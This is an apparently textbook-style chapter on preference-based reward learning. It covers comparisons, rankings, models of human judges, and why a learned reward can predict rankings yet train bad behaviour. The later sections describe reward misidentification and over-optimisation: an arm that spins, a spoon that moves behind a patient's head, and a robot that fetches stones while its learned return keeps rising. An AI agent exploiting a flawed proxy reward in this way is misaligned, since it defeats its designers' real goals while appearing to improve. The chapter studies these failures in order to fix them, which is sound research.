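The function ψ maps each option to a robot trajectory. For comparisons and demonstrations, the options are already trajectories, so ψ leaves them unchanged. A comparison has two options, while a demonstration has every trajectory the person could have produced. In the garden, the probability of choosing A → B → D is 0.88 when the only alternative is A → C → D, and 0.84 when all four trajectories are available.

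The translation is more useful for other kinds of feedback. When someone switches a robot off, she has chosen that over doing nothing. The first option corresponds to a trajectory in which the robot stays where it is, and the second to whatever it was about to do. Jeon and colleagues interpret corrections, spoken instructions and the state of a room in a similar way. For example, a carpet with no footprints suggests that people chose to walk around it.

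The formula also explains why one demonstration can be as informative as many comparisons. A choice between two trajectories provides at most one bit of information, while a choice among the 1,048,576 twenty-move trajectories in the garden could provide 20. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a room without walking on a rug. Comparing two routes that both reach the goal shows only that the rug is bad. A demonstration also shows that the goal is good, because the demonstrator could have gone elsewhere.

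Although comparisons and demonstrations share a formula, the options in a comparison are shown on the screen, while in a demonstration the algorithm has to assume which options the person was choosing from. If that assumption is wrong, the algorithm can draw the wrong conclusion, as it did about the driver who thought the gate at B was locked. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

The formula also leaves out the difference in computation, and it treats a demonstration as one choice of a whole trajectory, although in an uncertain environment a person can choose only her actions. Finally, the noise σ may differ between demonstrations and comparisons. Someone may be a good judge of driving but a poor driver, and an algorithm that assumes one noise level for both will give her demonstrations too much weight or her comparisons too little.

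### What only a demonstration shows

A ranking can order trajectories without showing whether any of them is good. If the judge ranks A → C → D above A → B → A and A → C → A, she may still find the muddy route unacceptable. When we learn from a demonstration, however, we assume that the person knew of nothing much better.

Demonstrations also show where to find good behaviour. Suppose a lock opens only after twenty correct turns, each left or right. A random attempt succeeds about once in a million tries, so a judge comparing random attempts would almost certainly see only failures. One demonstration shows the whole sequence. Comparisons could replace the demonstration if the judge could see partial progress, as Christiano's judges did in Enduro when a car moved closer to the one ahead. If the lock gave no sign of progress, the judge would have no basis for preferring one failed attempt to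 another.

Jeon and colleagues tested an algorithm that chose which kind of feedback to request next. In the environments they tried, demonstrations were the best choice early, when the algorithm had little information about the reward, and comparisons were better later for refining its estimate. One likely reason is that another demonstration adds little once the algorithm can predict it, while the algorithm can choose a comparison that tests whatever is still uncertain.

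Brown and colleagues also compared Bayesian REX with ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning on random grids small enough to run both methods. With more than five ranked but imperfect demonstrations, Bayesian REX did about as well as the ordinary method with the same number of optimal demonstrations. When both methods had only imperfect demonstrations, Bayesian REX was always significantly better, even against a version of the ordinary method that could learn from demonstrations labelled good or bad.

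With more than five optimal demonstrations and no ranking, the ordinary method did significantly better than Bayesian REX, which had to create its own preferences by ranking the demonstrations above random behaviour. Those preferences show only that an expert does better than chance, while the expert's actions also show which slightly worse alternatives she passed over at every step.

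## What must be true of the people who give the rankings?

The Bradley-Terry results so far hold only if people judge in the way the formula predicts. Methods that learn from rankings make up to six assumptions about them:

| Assumption | Methods that make it | What goes wrong if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| All the judges want the same thing | PIRL, Christiano's method, T-REX | The reward is a blend that may suit nobody |
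| Preferences don't go in a circle | Any method that gives each trajectory a single score | No reward fits, and the fitted one can reverse a preference |
| Errors become rarer as the gap in return grows | Christiano's method (apart from its allowance for random answers), T-REX, Bayesian REX | Extra data may not correct the errors |
| The noise level is constant | The same three | Careful answers count for too little and careless ones for too much |
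| Pairs are independent | T-REX and Bayesian REX, which split rankings into pairs | The method is too confident in its reward |
| People add up the rewards in the whole clip | Christiano's method, T-REX | The reward absorbs what the judge expected to happen next |

### Preferences that go in a circle

Suppose a judge compares three routes across a larger garden. X is the fastest and muddiest, Z is the slowest and cleanest, and Y is in between. X and Y look about equally muddy, and so do Y and Z, so she goes by speed and prefers X to Y and Y to Z. But Z is obviously cleaner than X, so she prefers Z to X. Each choice is reasonable, but no scores can reproduce all three, because X would have to score higher than Y, Y higher than Z, and Z higher than X. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) also explains that such cycles arise because different attributes decide different comparisons.

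A group's majority preferences can also form a cycle when no member's own preferences do. If three judges rank the routes X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, two prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. T-REX's crowd labels were majority votes of this kind. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward exists if and only if the preferences contain no cycle, and that any majority cycle contains a cycle of three, so a researcher only has to check triples.

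Software will fit a Bradley-Terry reward even when the judge's preferences form a cycle. If she chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, each 80 per cent of the time, the best fit gives all three routes the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. If she instead chooses X over Y and Y over Z 90 per cent of the time, but Z over X only 60 per cent of the time, the best fit gives X a score of 0.42, Y a score of 0 and Z a score of −0.42. It then predicts that she will choose X over Z 70 per cent of the time, although she usually chooses Z.

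*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a stricter test, which converts each probability p into its log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and adds up the log odds around each loop of comparisons. An exact Bradley-Terry reward exists only if every total is zero. For garden trajectories with returns of 3, 1 and 0, the total is 2 + 1 − 3 = 0. For the uneven cycle above, it is 2.2 + 2.2 + 0.4 = 4.8.

A judge can fail this test even if her order of preference is consistent. If she prefers X to Y with probability 0.88, and each of X and Y to Z with probability 0.73, her order is X, Y, Z, but the log-odds around the loop add up to 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 instead of 0. This can happen if she pays less attention to some pairs than to others. Passing the test doesn't show that the learned reward is right. A habit of choosing concise answers adds an amount to each answer's score that is the same in every comparison,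 so it cancels around every loop, and the test doesn't detect it even though it becomes part of the learned reward.

Some models do not give each behaviour a single score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model, which scores each pair directly and requires only that swapping the two items reverse the sign. It can represent a cycle, but then an agent has no highest-scoring behaviour to aim for. One response is to treat the problem as a game between two policies, won by the one whose behaviour people prefer. For the even cycle, the solution is to choose each route a third of the time.

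### The probability of a whole list

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. It assumes that the judge picks the best trajectory, then the best of those left, and so on down the list:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \succ \dots \succ \tau_K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{R(\tau_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{R(\tau_j)}}$$

Suppose a judge ranks the trajectories A → B → D, A → C → D and A → B → A, which have returns of 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these returns are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1.

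1. She puts A → B → D first with probability 20.1 / 23.8, or 0.844.
2. She puts A → C → D next with probability 2.7 / 3.7, or 0.731.
3. Only A → B → A is left, so its probability is 1.

The correct ranking therefore has a probability of about 0.62. If we treat the three pairs as independent, we get 0.881 × 0.953 × 0.731, or about 0.61.

Those figures are close, but the two calculations differ in how strongly the ranking counts against other rewards. Under the all-zero reward, each of the six possible orders has a probability of 1/6. Treating the three pairs as independent coin tosses gives each order a probability of only 1/8, because the tosses can also produce two cycles, which no ranking can contain. One correct ranking favours the true reward over the all-zero reward by 3.7 to 1 under Plackett-Luce, and by 4.9 to 1 if the pairs are treated as independent. With all four garden trajectories,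 the odds are 12.5 to 1 and 33 to 1, respectively.

The exaggeration grows with the length of the list. A ranking of 12 demonstrations is one of about 479 million possible orders, so it carries at most 28.8 bits of information, while 66 independent pairs could carry 66 bits. Bayesian REX multiplies the probabilities of all 66 pairs as if they were independent. Its sampled rewards therefore probably agree with each other more than one ranking justifies, which would make its lower bounds on performance too optimistic.

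Splitting rankings into pairs does less harm when a method needs only one best estimate. In a Plackett-Luce list, the order of any two items follows Bradley-Terry, so the pairs still lead to the right reward given enough lists. But errors come in clusters. A judge who puts the best of 12 demonstrations last gets 11 of the 66 pairs wrong. Testing a reward on held-back pairs is also too easy if the training pairs come from the same ranking, because the training pairs imply many of the answers. Christiano's judges avoided these problems by comparing each pair separately, although one contractor's answers could still share a bias.

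### Errors that more data won't fix

A Bradley-Terry judge picks the better trajectory more often than the worse one, so enough answers will reveal the right order. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested this with 300,000 comparisons, reversing 33.6 per cent of them with simulated noise. The results followed the same trend as without noise, though slightly less closely, and the researchers suspect that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

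Human errors can also be systematic. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) checked people's labels for two sets of recordings of a simulated hand handling a pen. The labels contradicted the task's own reward 60 per cent of the time in one set and 55 per cent in the other. The paper calls this noise, but random labels would contradict the reward only about half the time. Unless the excess is a sampling accident, these people were judging by a standard other than the task's reward, and more labels of the same kind would reinforce that standard.

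Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated errors that depend on what a clip shows, how similar two clips are, or how far apart their returns are. In most of their settings, a plain method could outperform the leading method for resisting noise. One likely reason is that such methods look for labels that are inconsistent with the rest. This works for random errors, but errors that follow a pattern are consistent with each other. The researchers found similar patterns in the mistakes of language models acting as judges, so replacing people with a language model doesn't remove the problem.

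The noise level can also differ between judges, so *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* gives each judge a reliability. For the two garden routes to the door, a reliability of 1 gives the usual probability of 0.88. A reliability of 0 gives 0.5, so the judge's answers have no influence. A reliability of −1 gives 0.12, so the algorithm learns from the opposite of her answers. But reversing the sign of every reliability and every reward leaves all the predictions unchanged. Using the method therefore requires some reason to believe that most judges have positive reliabilities. A judge whose answers the algorithm reverses may also be competent but want something else.

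### B-Pref's simulated judges

Systematic testing of imperfect judges began in 2021. Until then, researchers usually simulated a perfect judge, who always preferred the clip with the higher true return. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, added five imperfect ones:

| Simulated judge | How she differs from a perfect judge |
|---|---|
| Stochastic | Chooses with Bradley-Terry probabilities |
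| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time |
| Skipping | Declines to answer when both clips have a low return |
| Equal | Calls it a tie when the returns are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 10 per cent less weight than the one after it |

The myopic judge breaks the assumption that people judge the whole clip. In a clip of 25 steps, she gives the first step only 8 per cent as much weight as the last. A reward learned from her answers can fail to penalise a bad start if the clip ends well.

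Lee and colleagues tested an updated version of Christiano's method and a second algorithm, PEBBLE, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. PEBBLE practises varied behaviour before the first question and relabels its old experience whenever the reward changes. Both algorithms learned fairly efficiently from the perfect, skipping and equal judges, but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistaken ones. On a four-legged walking task, ties and skipped questions were more useful than perfect answers. This may be because a perfect judge has to choose a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, which can teach the algorithm a distinction that hardly matters.

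These results are for algorithms from 2021, but later work still uses the same simulated judges, including *RIME* (2024), a method for noisy preferences. Every judge has the same goal, starts from the sum of the true rewards, and has only one flaw. Success on B-Pref therefore provides no evidence that a method works for judges who want different things or who don't add up rewards at all.

### Judges who want different things

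The two annotators of Sugiyama's dialogues ordered only 63 per cent of pairs the same way. The usual remedy for such disagreement is a majority vote. If each judge is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 78 per cent of the time and a majority of five 84 per cent, provided the judges share a goal and make their mistakes independently.

A vote cannot reconcile different goals. If 60 per cent of people want the clean route and 40 per cent want the fast one, the majority label omits the minority's preference. Fitting a Bradley-Terry reward to all the individual answers keeps the split but represents it as a gap of only 0.4 in return between the routes, as if everyone were nearly indifferent.

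*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) shows how much results can depend on who gives the preferences. Its main experiments used a simulated perfect judge, and its method of choosing questions did as well as or better than the alternatives on most tasks. On preferences from a real crowd, none of the tested methods predicted the answers well, and choosing questions worked no better than asking them at random. The researchers think the crowd probably mixed several preferences, but they did not test this.

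One solution is to learn several rewards at once. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, give the example of a robot putting away a banana. The shelf for fruit is full, the shelf with some room holds cooked meals, and the emptiest shelf is for toys. People disagree about which is best, and a single reward fitted to their answers is likely to fail. The researchers assume that each ranking comes from one of M reward functions, and that reward m produces a share αₘ of the rankings:

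$$P(\tau_1 \succ \dots \succ \tau_K) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{R_m(\tau_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{R_m(\tau_j)}}$$

The algorithm estimates the rewards and the shares together, and selects the ranking questions that should be most informative about both. It doesn't sort the data by person, because that would leave little data for each one, and because the same driver may be timid on most days and aggressive when in a hurry.

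This approach needs rankings, because anonymous pairwise comparisons can't reveal the groups. Suppose half the judges rank three shelves X-Y-Z and the other half rank them Z-Y-X. Judges then split evenly on every pair, just as they would if half ranked the shelves Y-X-Z and half Z-X-Y, or if everyone answered at random. Rankings of all three shelves distinguish these cases, since Y is always in the middle in the first case and X is in the second. Recording which judge gave each answer would also help, because a consistent judge's answers on all three pairs amount to a ranking.

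How long must the rankings be? *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that at least three items are necessary. Myers and colleagues give a condition that is sufficient, apart from exceptional cases: rankings of K items identify M rewards if

$$M \le \left\lfloor \frac{K-2}{2} \right\rfloor!$$

By this rule, rankings of six items are enough for two rewards, and rankings of eight are enough for six. Shorter lists may work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The researchers tested the method on a simulated lunar lander and a real robot with several users, and found that it needed less data than the methods they adapted for comparison.

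Recent work applies similar ideas to neural networks. *PrefMoE* (2026) replaces the single reward model with several specialised ones, so that conflicting labels from a crowd or a language model don't all have to fit one pattern. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) looks for the main directions in which people's preferences vary, without knowing who gave which answer. It is designed for longer control tasks, whereas an earlier method that inferred a hidden variable for each annotator worked only for one-step decisions. Even after the preferences are separated, someone still has to decide which of them the agent should follow.

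### Ratings and refusals to choose

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) ask the judge to put each clip into a class, such as "bad", "neutral" or "good", because a ranking doesn't show whether anything in it is good. El Asri's method treats a rating as a measurement of the return, but White and colleagues set the boundaries between classes according to how often the judge uses each one. If she calls six of ten clips bad, the boundary between "bad" and the next class falls between the sixth- and seventh-lowest predicted returns. A harsh judge and a lenient one can then give different ratings but lead to the same reward, which was Sugiyama's aim in discarding the scores.

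With simulated judges, ratings could beat comparisons, but the best number of classes depended on the task. On a two-legged walker, five or six classes did better than comparisons. On a four-legged one, two or three did better, and adding more made performance worse. The simulated ratings had evenly spaced boundaries, which may have caused the decline. White and colleagues also found that people considered rating less demanding and less frustrating than comparing. The class boundaries in their method depend on which clips the judge sees, so a "good" rating means little if she sees only bad clips and spreads her ratings across the classes.

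Christiano's algorithm discarded every "can't tell" answer. Drago and colleagues argue that such an answer can be informative, because it may show that two goals conflict. Their model gives each trajectory a separate return for each goal, and the score for "incomparable" rises with the spread, across goals, of the differences between the two trajectories' returns. Suppose one car trip is better than another by 2 on speed and worse by 2 on safety. With typical settings (1 for conflict sensitivity and the tendency to call ties, 0 for the tendency to call pairs incomparable), the judge answers "incomparable" 78 per cent of the time. If the first trip is better by 2 on both goals, she answers "incomparable" 9 per cent of the time and prefers the first trip 66 per cent of the time.

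The extra option makes the reward harder to fit. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more goals, no model that handles all four answers sensibly has a convex loss, so training can end at a solution that isn't the best. The researcher also has to know the number of goals in advance.

### Do people add up rewards?

Christiano's method and T-REX assume that a judge compares the sums of the rewards in two clips, called their partial returns. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues challenged this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They proposed that people compare regret, meaning how far the decisions in each clip fell short of the best ones:

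$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^{*}(s_t) - Q^{*}(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

V\*(s) is the best expected return available from state s, and Q\* is the optimal action value, as before. The probability of a preference has the Bradley-Terry form, but with lower regret in place of higher return:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1))}}$$

Suppose a robot in a corridor is three steps from its goal and loses 1 for every step. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. The clip towards the goal has a regret of 0. The clip away from the goal leaves the robot five steps from it, so the robot will lose 7 in total instead of 3, a regret of 4. The regret model predicts that 98 per cent of judges will choose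 the clip towards the goal.

The partial return and regret models can also predict opposite preferences. Knox and colleagues compare a clip of a car speeding towards a wall, which ends before the car hits it, with a clip of a car that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the scrape lowers the second clip's return, but the second clip has the lower regret. When outcomes are uncertain, a poor decision can also have a high partial return, such as buying a lottery ticket that happens to win.

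To find out how people judge, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 workers online. They taught the workers to drive a delivery van around a grid and told them the rewards in dollars: 50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and small amounts for road surfaces, coins and roadblocks. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. The researchers removed 58 people who did badly on a comprehension test and another 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 50 people and 1,812 preferences.

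| Model of preference | Loss on held-back answers | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.573 | 0.56 |
| Free weights on start, rewards and end | 0.548 | 0.58 |

The last column converts the average loss back into a probability. Regret predicted people better, but neither model predicted them well. The researchers chose many of the pairs because the models disagreed on them, so ordinary pairs might be easier to predict. In the last row, people gave the value of the clip's final state 94 per cent as much weight as the clip's rewards, and the value of its starting state 53 per cent as much. The regret model gives all three equal weight, and partial return ignores the two state values. People therefore considered what could happen after the clip ended, but they only partly corrected for a good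 or bad start.

Knox and colleagues also tried adding a fixed chance of random answers, as Christiano had, and estimated that chance from the data. Adding it did not change any model's loss. This is weak evidence against Christiano's allowance for random answers, because Knox's team had already excluded the people most likely to answer carelessly.

When the training sets were small, rewards learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the partial-return model. With a few hundred answers or more, rewards from both models always did. Part of the regret model's advantage came from a known weakness of comparing clips of equal length: the comparisons don't determine the constant added to every reward. With only the first batch of data, the partial-return model led to worse results than random driving, so the researchers collected extra pairs that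 included clips ending early.

Regret is hard to compute because V\* and Q\* depend on the reward that the algorithm is trying to learn, so the algorithm must repeat the planning that made ordinary inverse reinforcement learning slow. Knox and colleagues reduced this work by preparing approximate values from 70 other reward functions. Contrastive preference learning, a 2023 method, avoids the problem by learning a policy without learning a reward function.

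### Replies to the regret model

Learning from regret also requires that the judge know what the best decisions are. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a judge who wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge of a grid will reappear on the right, next to some treasure, so she prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. An algorithm that uses regret and the correct map cannot attribute her preference to the treasure, and infers that she values the left edge itself.

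Their alternative is the bootstrapped return, which adds the judge's own estimate of what will follow to the partial return:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

V doesn't have to be correct. The algorithm learns it from her answers along with the reward, so her mistaken hope for the left edge becomes part of V, and the algorithm still assigns the reward to the treasure. Marklund and Van Roy prove that under their assumptions, any reward and V that reproduce her preferences between clips also give the right reward for judging whole futures. This holds even if people use partial return, since V can then be zero everywhere. But they assume that the judge expects a clip to affect what follows only temporarily, which is hard to accept for a clip that ends in a fatal crash.

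As evidence that people think ahead, they also cite Christiano's finding that learned rewards can anticipate later success. That finding came from the robots trained on synthetic answers, which depended on partial return alone, so it can't show how people judge. Enduro is better evidence, because its human judges rewarded progress towards passing a car.

Later researchers have not settled on one model. *SP3O* (2026) uses a model between partial return and regret. It includes the value of what may follow a clip, on the grounds that a person watching can imagine how the clip will continue, but it assumes less than regret does about what that person knows. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids choosing between the two by comparing whole trajectories. Partial return and regret predict the same preference if both trajectories have deterministic outcomes,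 start in the same state and run to the end of the task. However, comparing whole trajectories makes it harder for the algorithm to work out which steps mattered.

### Teaching people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people judge clips instead of changing the formula. They taught everyone the rewards in the delivery task. Some people then saw each clip's partial return or regret on the screen, others learned to calculate one of these quantities, and a third set were only asked a different question. The control groups got no such help and answered a neutral question, usually "Which path do you prefer?"

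| Change | Target | People in changed and control groups | Did answers move towards the target? | Was the learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | Partial return | 39 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Number on screen | Regret | 43 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 and 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 and 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10 and 10 | Yes | Yes |
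| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10 and 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9 and 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 and 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

The question for partial return was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the question for regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Changing one sentence takes little effort, but the effect was small. In a version of the task with random outcomes, neither new question moved answers significantly towards its target model, and one moved them towards a different model.

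Training is more promising, especially where people learned to use partial return in one task and kept using it in another. This transfer matters because a real judge couldn't practise on the true reward of the task she is there to define. Training in regret didn't carry over in the same way, perhaps because calculating it tired people out. The control group's answers were also already closer to regret than the trained group's were to partial return, so training in regret had less room to improve them.

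The statistical tests treat each preference as a separate observation, although ten people supplied all the answers in a typical group. Answers from the same person are likely to be similar, so the tests overstate certainty, much as splitting one ranking into pairs and treating them as independent does. The researchers based the last column of the table on their reading of performance curves, without a significance test.

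Christiano's instructions told people to ignore how a clip began and judge only what happened in it. This was an informal attempt at the same thing, since it steers people towards partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that it may be better to ask people to judge both outcomes and decisions. A person can judge that winning a lottery is better than losing and also that buying the ticket was a mistake. An algorithm could learn from both judgments if each answer were labelled with the question it answered.

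## Why can a reward that predicts the rankings still train bad behaviour?

Even if every judge fits the model perfectly, a learned reward can rank new pairs correctly and still train an agent to do the wrong thing. Researchers usually test a reward on held-back comparisons from the same collection of trajectories as the training data. Reinforcement learning then searches for behaviour with the highest learned return, which may be unlike anything in that collection. If the learned reward is too high somewhere the agent can reach, the agent tends to learn to go there.

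Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward is optimal for this method if it orders every possible pair of answers correctly. But no held-back test covers every possible pair, and high accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't guarantee high accuracy on unusual ones.

### Apples and stones

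Suppose the garden robot now collects apples in a basket. The judge, who cares only about the number of apples, has ranked trips that brought back one, two and three apples. The robot also measures the basket's load, in units of one apple's weight. The table shows the returns under three possible rewards: one point per apple, one point per unit of load, and half a point per apple plus half a point per unit of load.

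| Trip | In the ranking? | Apples only | Load only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One apple | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two apples | Yes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Three apples | Yes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Four apples | No | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A basket of stones | No | 0 | 10 | 5 |

All three rewards order the ranked trips correctly and give every pair the same Bradley-Terry probability. More comparisons of apple trips can't distinguish them, and neither can a held-out trip with four apples. But if the robot can find at most four apples, the load reward trains it to fetch stones.

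The half-and-half reward also predicts the rankings, and a standard fit would choose it because regularisation penalises the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 0.5 for two weights of 0.5 and 1 for a single weight of 1.

A single comparison between one apple and the basket of stones would expose the flaw in the load reward, because that reward gives the judge's choice a probability of about 1 in 8,000. But people are unlikely to include stones in a comparison until a robot has brought some.

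### An arm that spins instead of reaching

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of this problem. It uses the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward has a low test error but trains a policy that does badly under the true reward.

Their main tasks were moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. They added different amounts of random action to an expert policy to produce 324 trajectories per task. A program then compared all 52,326 pairs by true return. They trained a small neural network on these comparisons, then trained a policy using the network's output as its reward.

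| Task | Accuracy on held-back pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The bad policies had higher returns under the learned reward than the good ones, so poor reinforcement learning can't explain these failures. In the reaching task, the policy trained on the learned reward had a return of 45.0 under that reward, compared with 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward. Under the true reward, their returns were −42.7 and −5.6, respectively.

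In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Faster joint movement was associated with slightly higher rewards in the training data, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. Even with that small weight, the arm earned a large return by spinning much faster than in any recorded trajectory. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly every recorded trajectory. The network learned to reward a decrease in the signed distance to the mouth, which keeps decreasing after the spoon passes the mouth and moves behind the patient's head.

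Several conditions affected the results:

- **Irrelevant inputs.** The reaching policy improved greatly when the researchers removed joint angles and speeds from the reward network's inputs. This did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was the distance to the mouth, which the reward network needs.
- **Wrong or missing labels.** Simulated judges who made mistakes or skipped poor pairs led to much worse policies, although test accuracy stayed high. Skipping had been fairly harmless in B-Pref, where the algorithms collected new clips during training.
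- **Hidden causes.** When the reward network could not observe the food, feeding success fell from 97 to 4 per cent. A policy with the same limited view succeeded 99 per cent of the time when it trained on the true reward.
- **Complicated goals.** Scratching requires contact, movement and limited force all at once. The network had the information to work this out but did not, and performance rose sharply only when the researchers added an input that directly indicated a successful scratch.

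Larger networks gave mixed results. More data raised success in the feeding task from 6 per cent with 780 comparisons to 60 per cent with 52,326. In the reaching task, success rose only from 4 to 10 per cent, and the true return got worse.

These experiments used small networks and computed preferences, and many of the test pairs were probably easy because they mixed expert and random behaviour. Later studies found the same failure by planting a false clue. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained rewards for picking up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in the training data. The standard method correctly ordered 98 per cent of pairs similar to the training data, but only 54 per cent after the researchers swapped the colours. With camera images as input, accuracy fell from 83 to 17 per cent, so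 the reward usually favoured the small red cube.

In language models, the false clue can be the length or style of an answer, as *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes. The paper proposes a reward model designed to filter out such features.

A misidentified reward can also go unnoticed for a long time. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) trained rewards for balancing a pole on a cart while keeping the cart near the middle of its track. In the training data, the pole usually fell long before the cart could leave the permitted area, so the network learned almost nothing about the cart's position. From the usual starting point, a policy trained on the best learned reward scored a perfect 200. When the cart started at the edge of the area, its score fell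 to about 8, compared with 172 for a policy trained on the true reward.

### How true reward rises and then falls

An agent doesn't have to optimise a flawed reward completely. More optimisation usually improves the true return as well, up to a point, and after that it starts to do harm. Researchers call the harmful stage over-optimisation.

To measure how far a policy π has moved from its starting policy π₀, they use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

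$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_{\tau} \pi(\tau) \log \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

Suppose the apple robot starts with a policy π₀ that brings one apple on 90 per cent of trips, four apples on 9.9 per cent, and stones on 0.1 per cent. It trains on the half-and-half reward minus β times its divergence from π₀. The best policy gives each trip τ a probability proportional to π₀(τ)e^{R(τ)/β}, where R is the learned return.

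| Penalty weight β | Divergence | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.10 | 3.01 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 4.01 | 3.67 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 4.60 | 1.60 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 5.00 | 0.02 |

At first the robot mostly replaces single apples with four apples, which improves both returns. As the penalty weakens, it replaces the four apples with stones. The learned return rises throughout, so a programmer who watches only that number sees steady progress.

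Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern in language models in 2023. They used a large reward model in place of a human judge and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. For best-of-n sampling, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* gives their result in the form

$$R_{\text{true}} = d_0 + d_1\sqrt{K} - d_2 K$$

where K measures the amount of optimisation and grows with log n. The square root dominates at first and the negative term later, so the true reward peaks at K = (d₁/2d₂)². Direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, shows the same rise and fall, sometimes before it has gone through the data once.

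*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds the effect of the number of comparisons, M. In its theoretical model, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

A policy that moves further than about log M from its start should therefore gain nothing more, and it risks over-optimisation. Doubling M, the number of comparisons, raises that limit by only 0.7. In the experiments, the best gain closely followed the square root of log M as M rose from 600 to 300,000. If the gain were exactly proportional to that root, this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only 40 per cent. For the smallest reward models, however, log M itself fitted about equally well. The judge was again a large reward model, so these results don't include mistakes that people would make.

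### New comparisons during training

The most direct remedy is to keep asking judges about the agent's latest behaviour, as Christiano and colleagues did to avoid endless Pong rallies.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained small language models over four rounds. In each round, they collected preferences on the latest policy's answers, retrained the reward model and optimised the policy again. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round, and retraining the reward model on all the comparisons so far worked much better than using only the latest or a sample. But most versions gained little after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Restarting from the original policy each time was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover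 from early over-optimisation.

Tien and colleagues had less success with robots. They repeated the cycle 50 times, each time comparing ten new trajectories with each other and with the old ones, and the policies still did badly. They describe this test as preliminary, and each round included only brief retraining, but it shows that fresh comparisons do not guarantee good behaviour. The method also corrects bad behaviour only after the agent has shown it, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be elsewhere.

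Asking better questions might reveal the errors earlier. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested this on small grids. In one task, the robot carries a glass of water to a goal and stops, so the ripples die down just as it succeeds. A reward for still water fits this data, but the robot can earn it by stopping anywhere. Two standard ways of choosing informative pairs were often no better than the ordinary method, and both regularly led to the wrong goal. Inserting each chosen trajectory into a complete ranking gave higher average returns on five of the six tasks, but the statistical evidence is weak because each task had only five runs. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) first detects which features the data leave undetermined, then asks about those.

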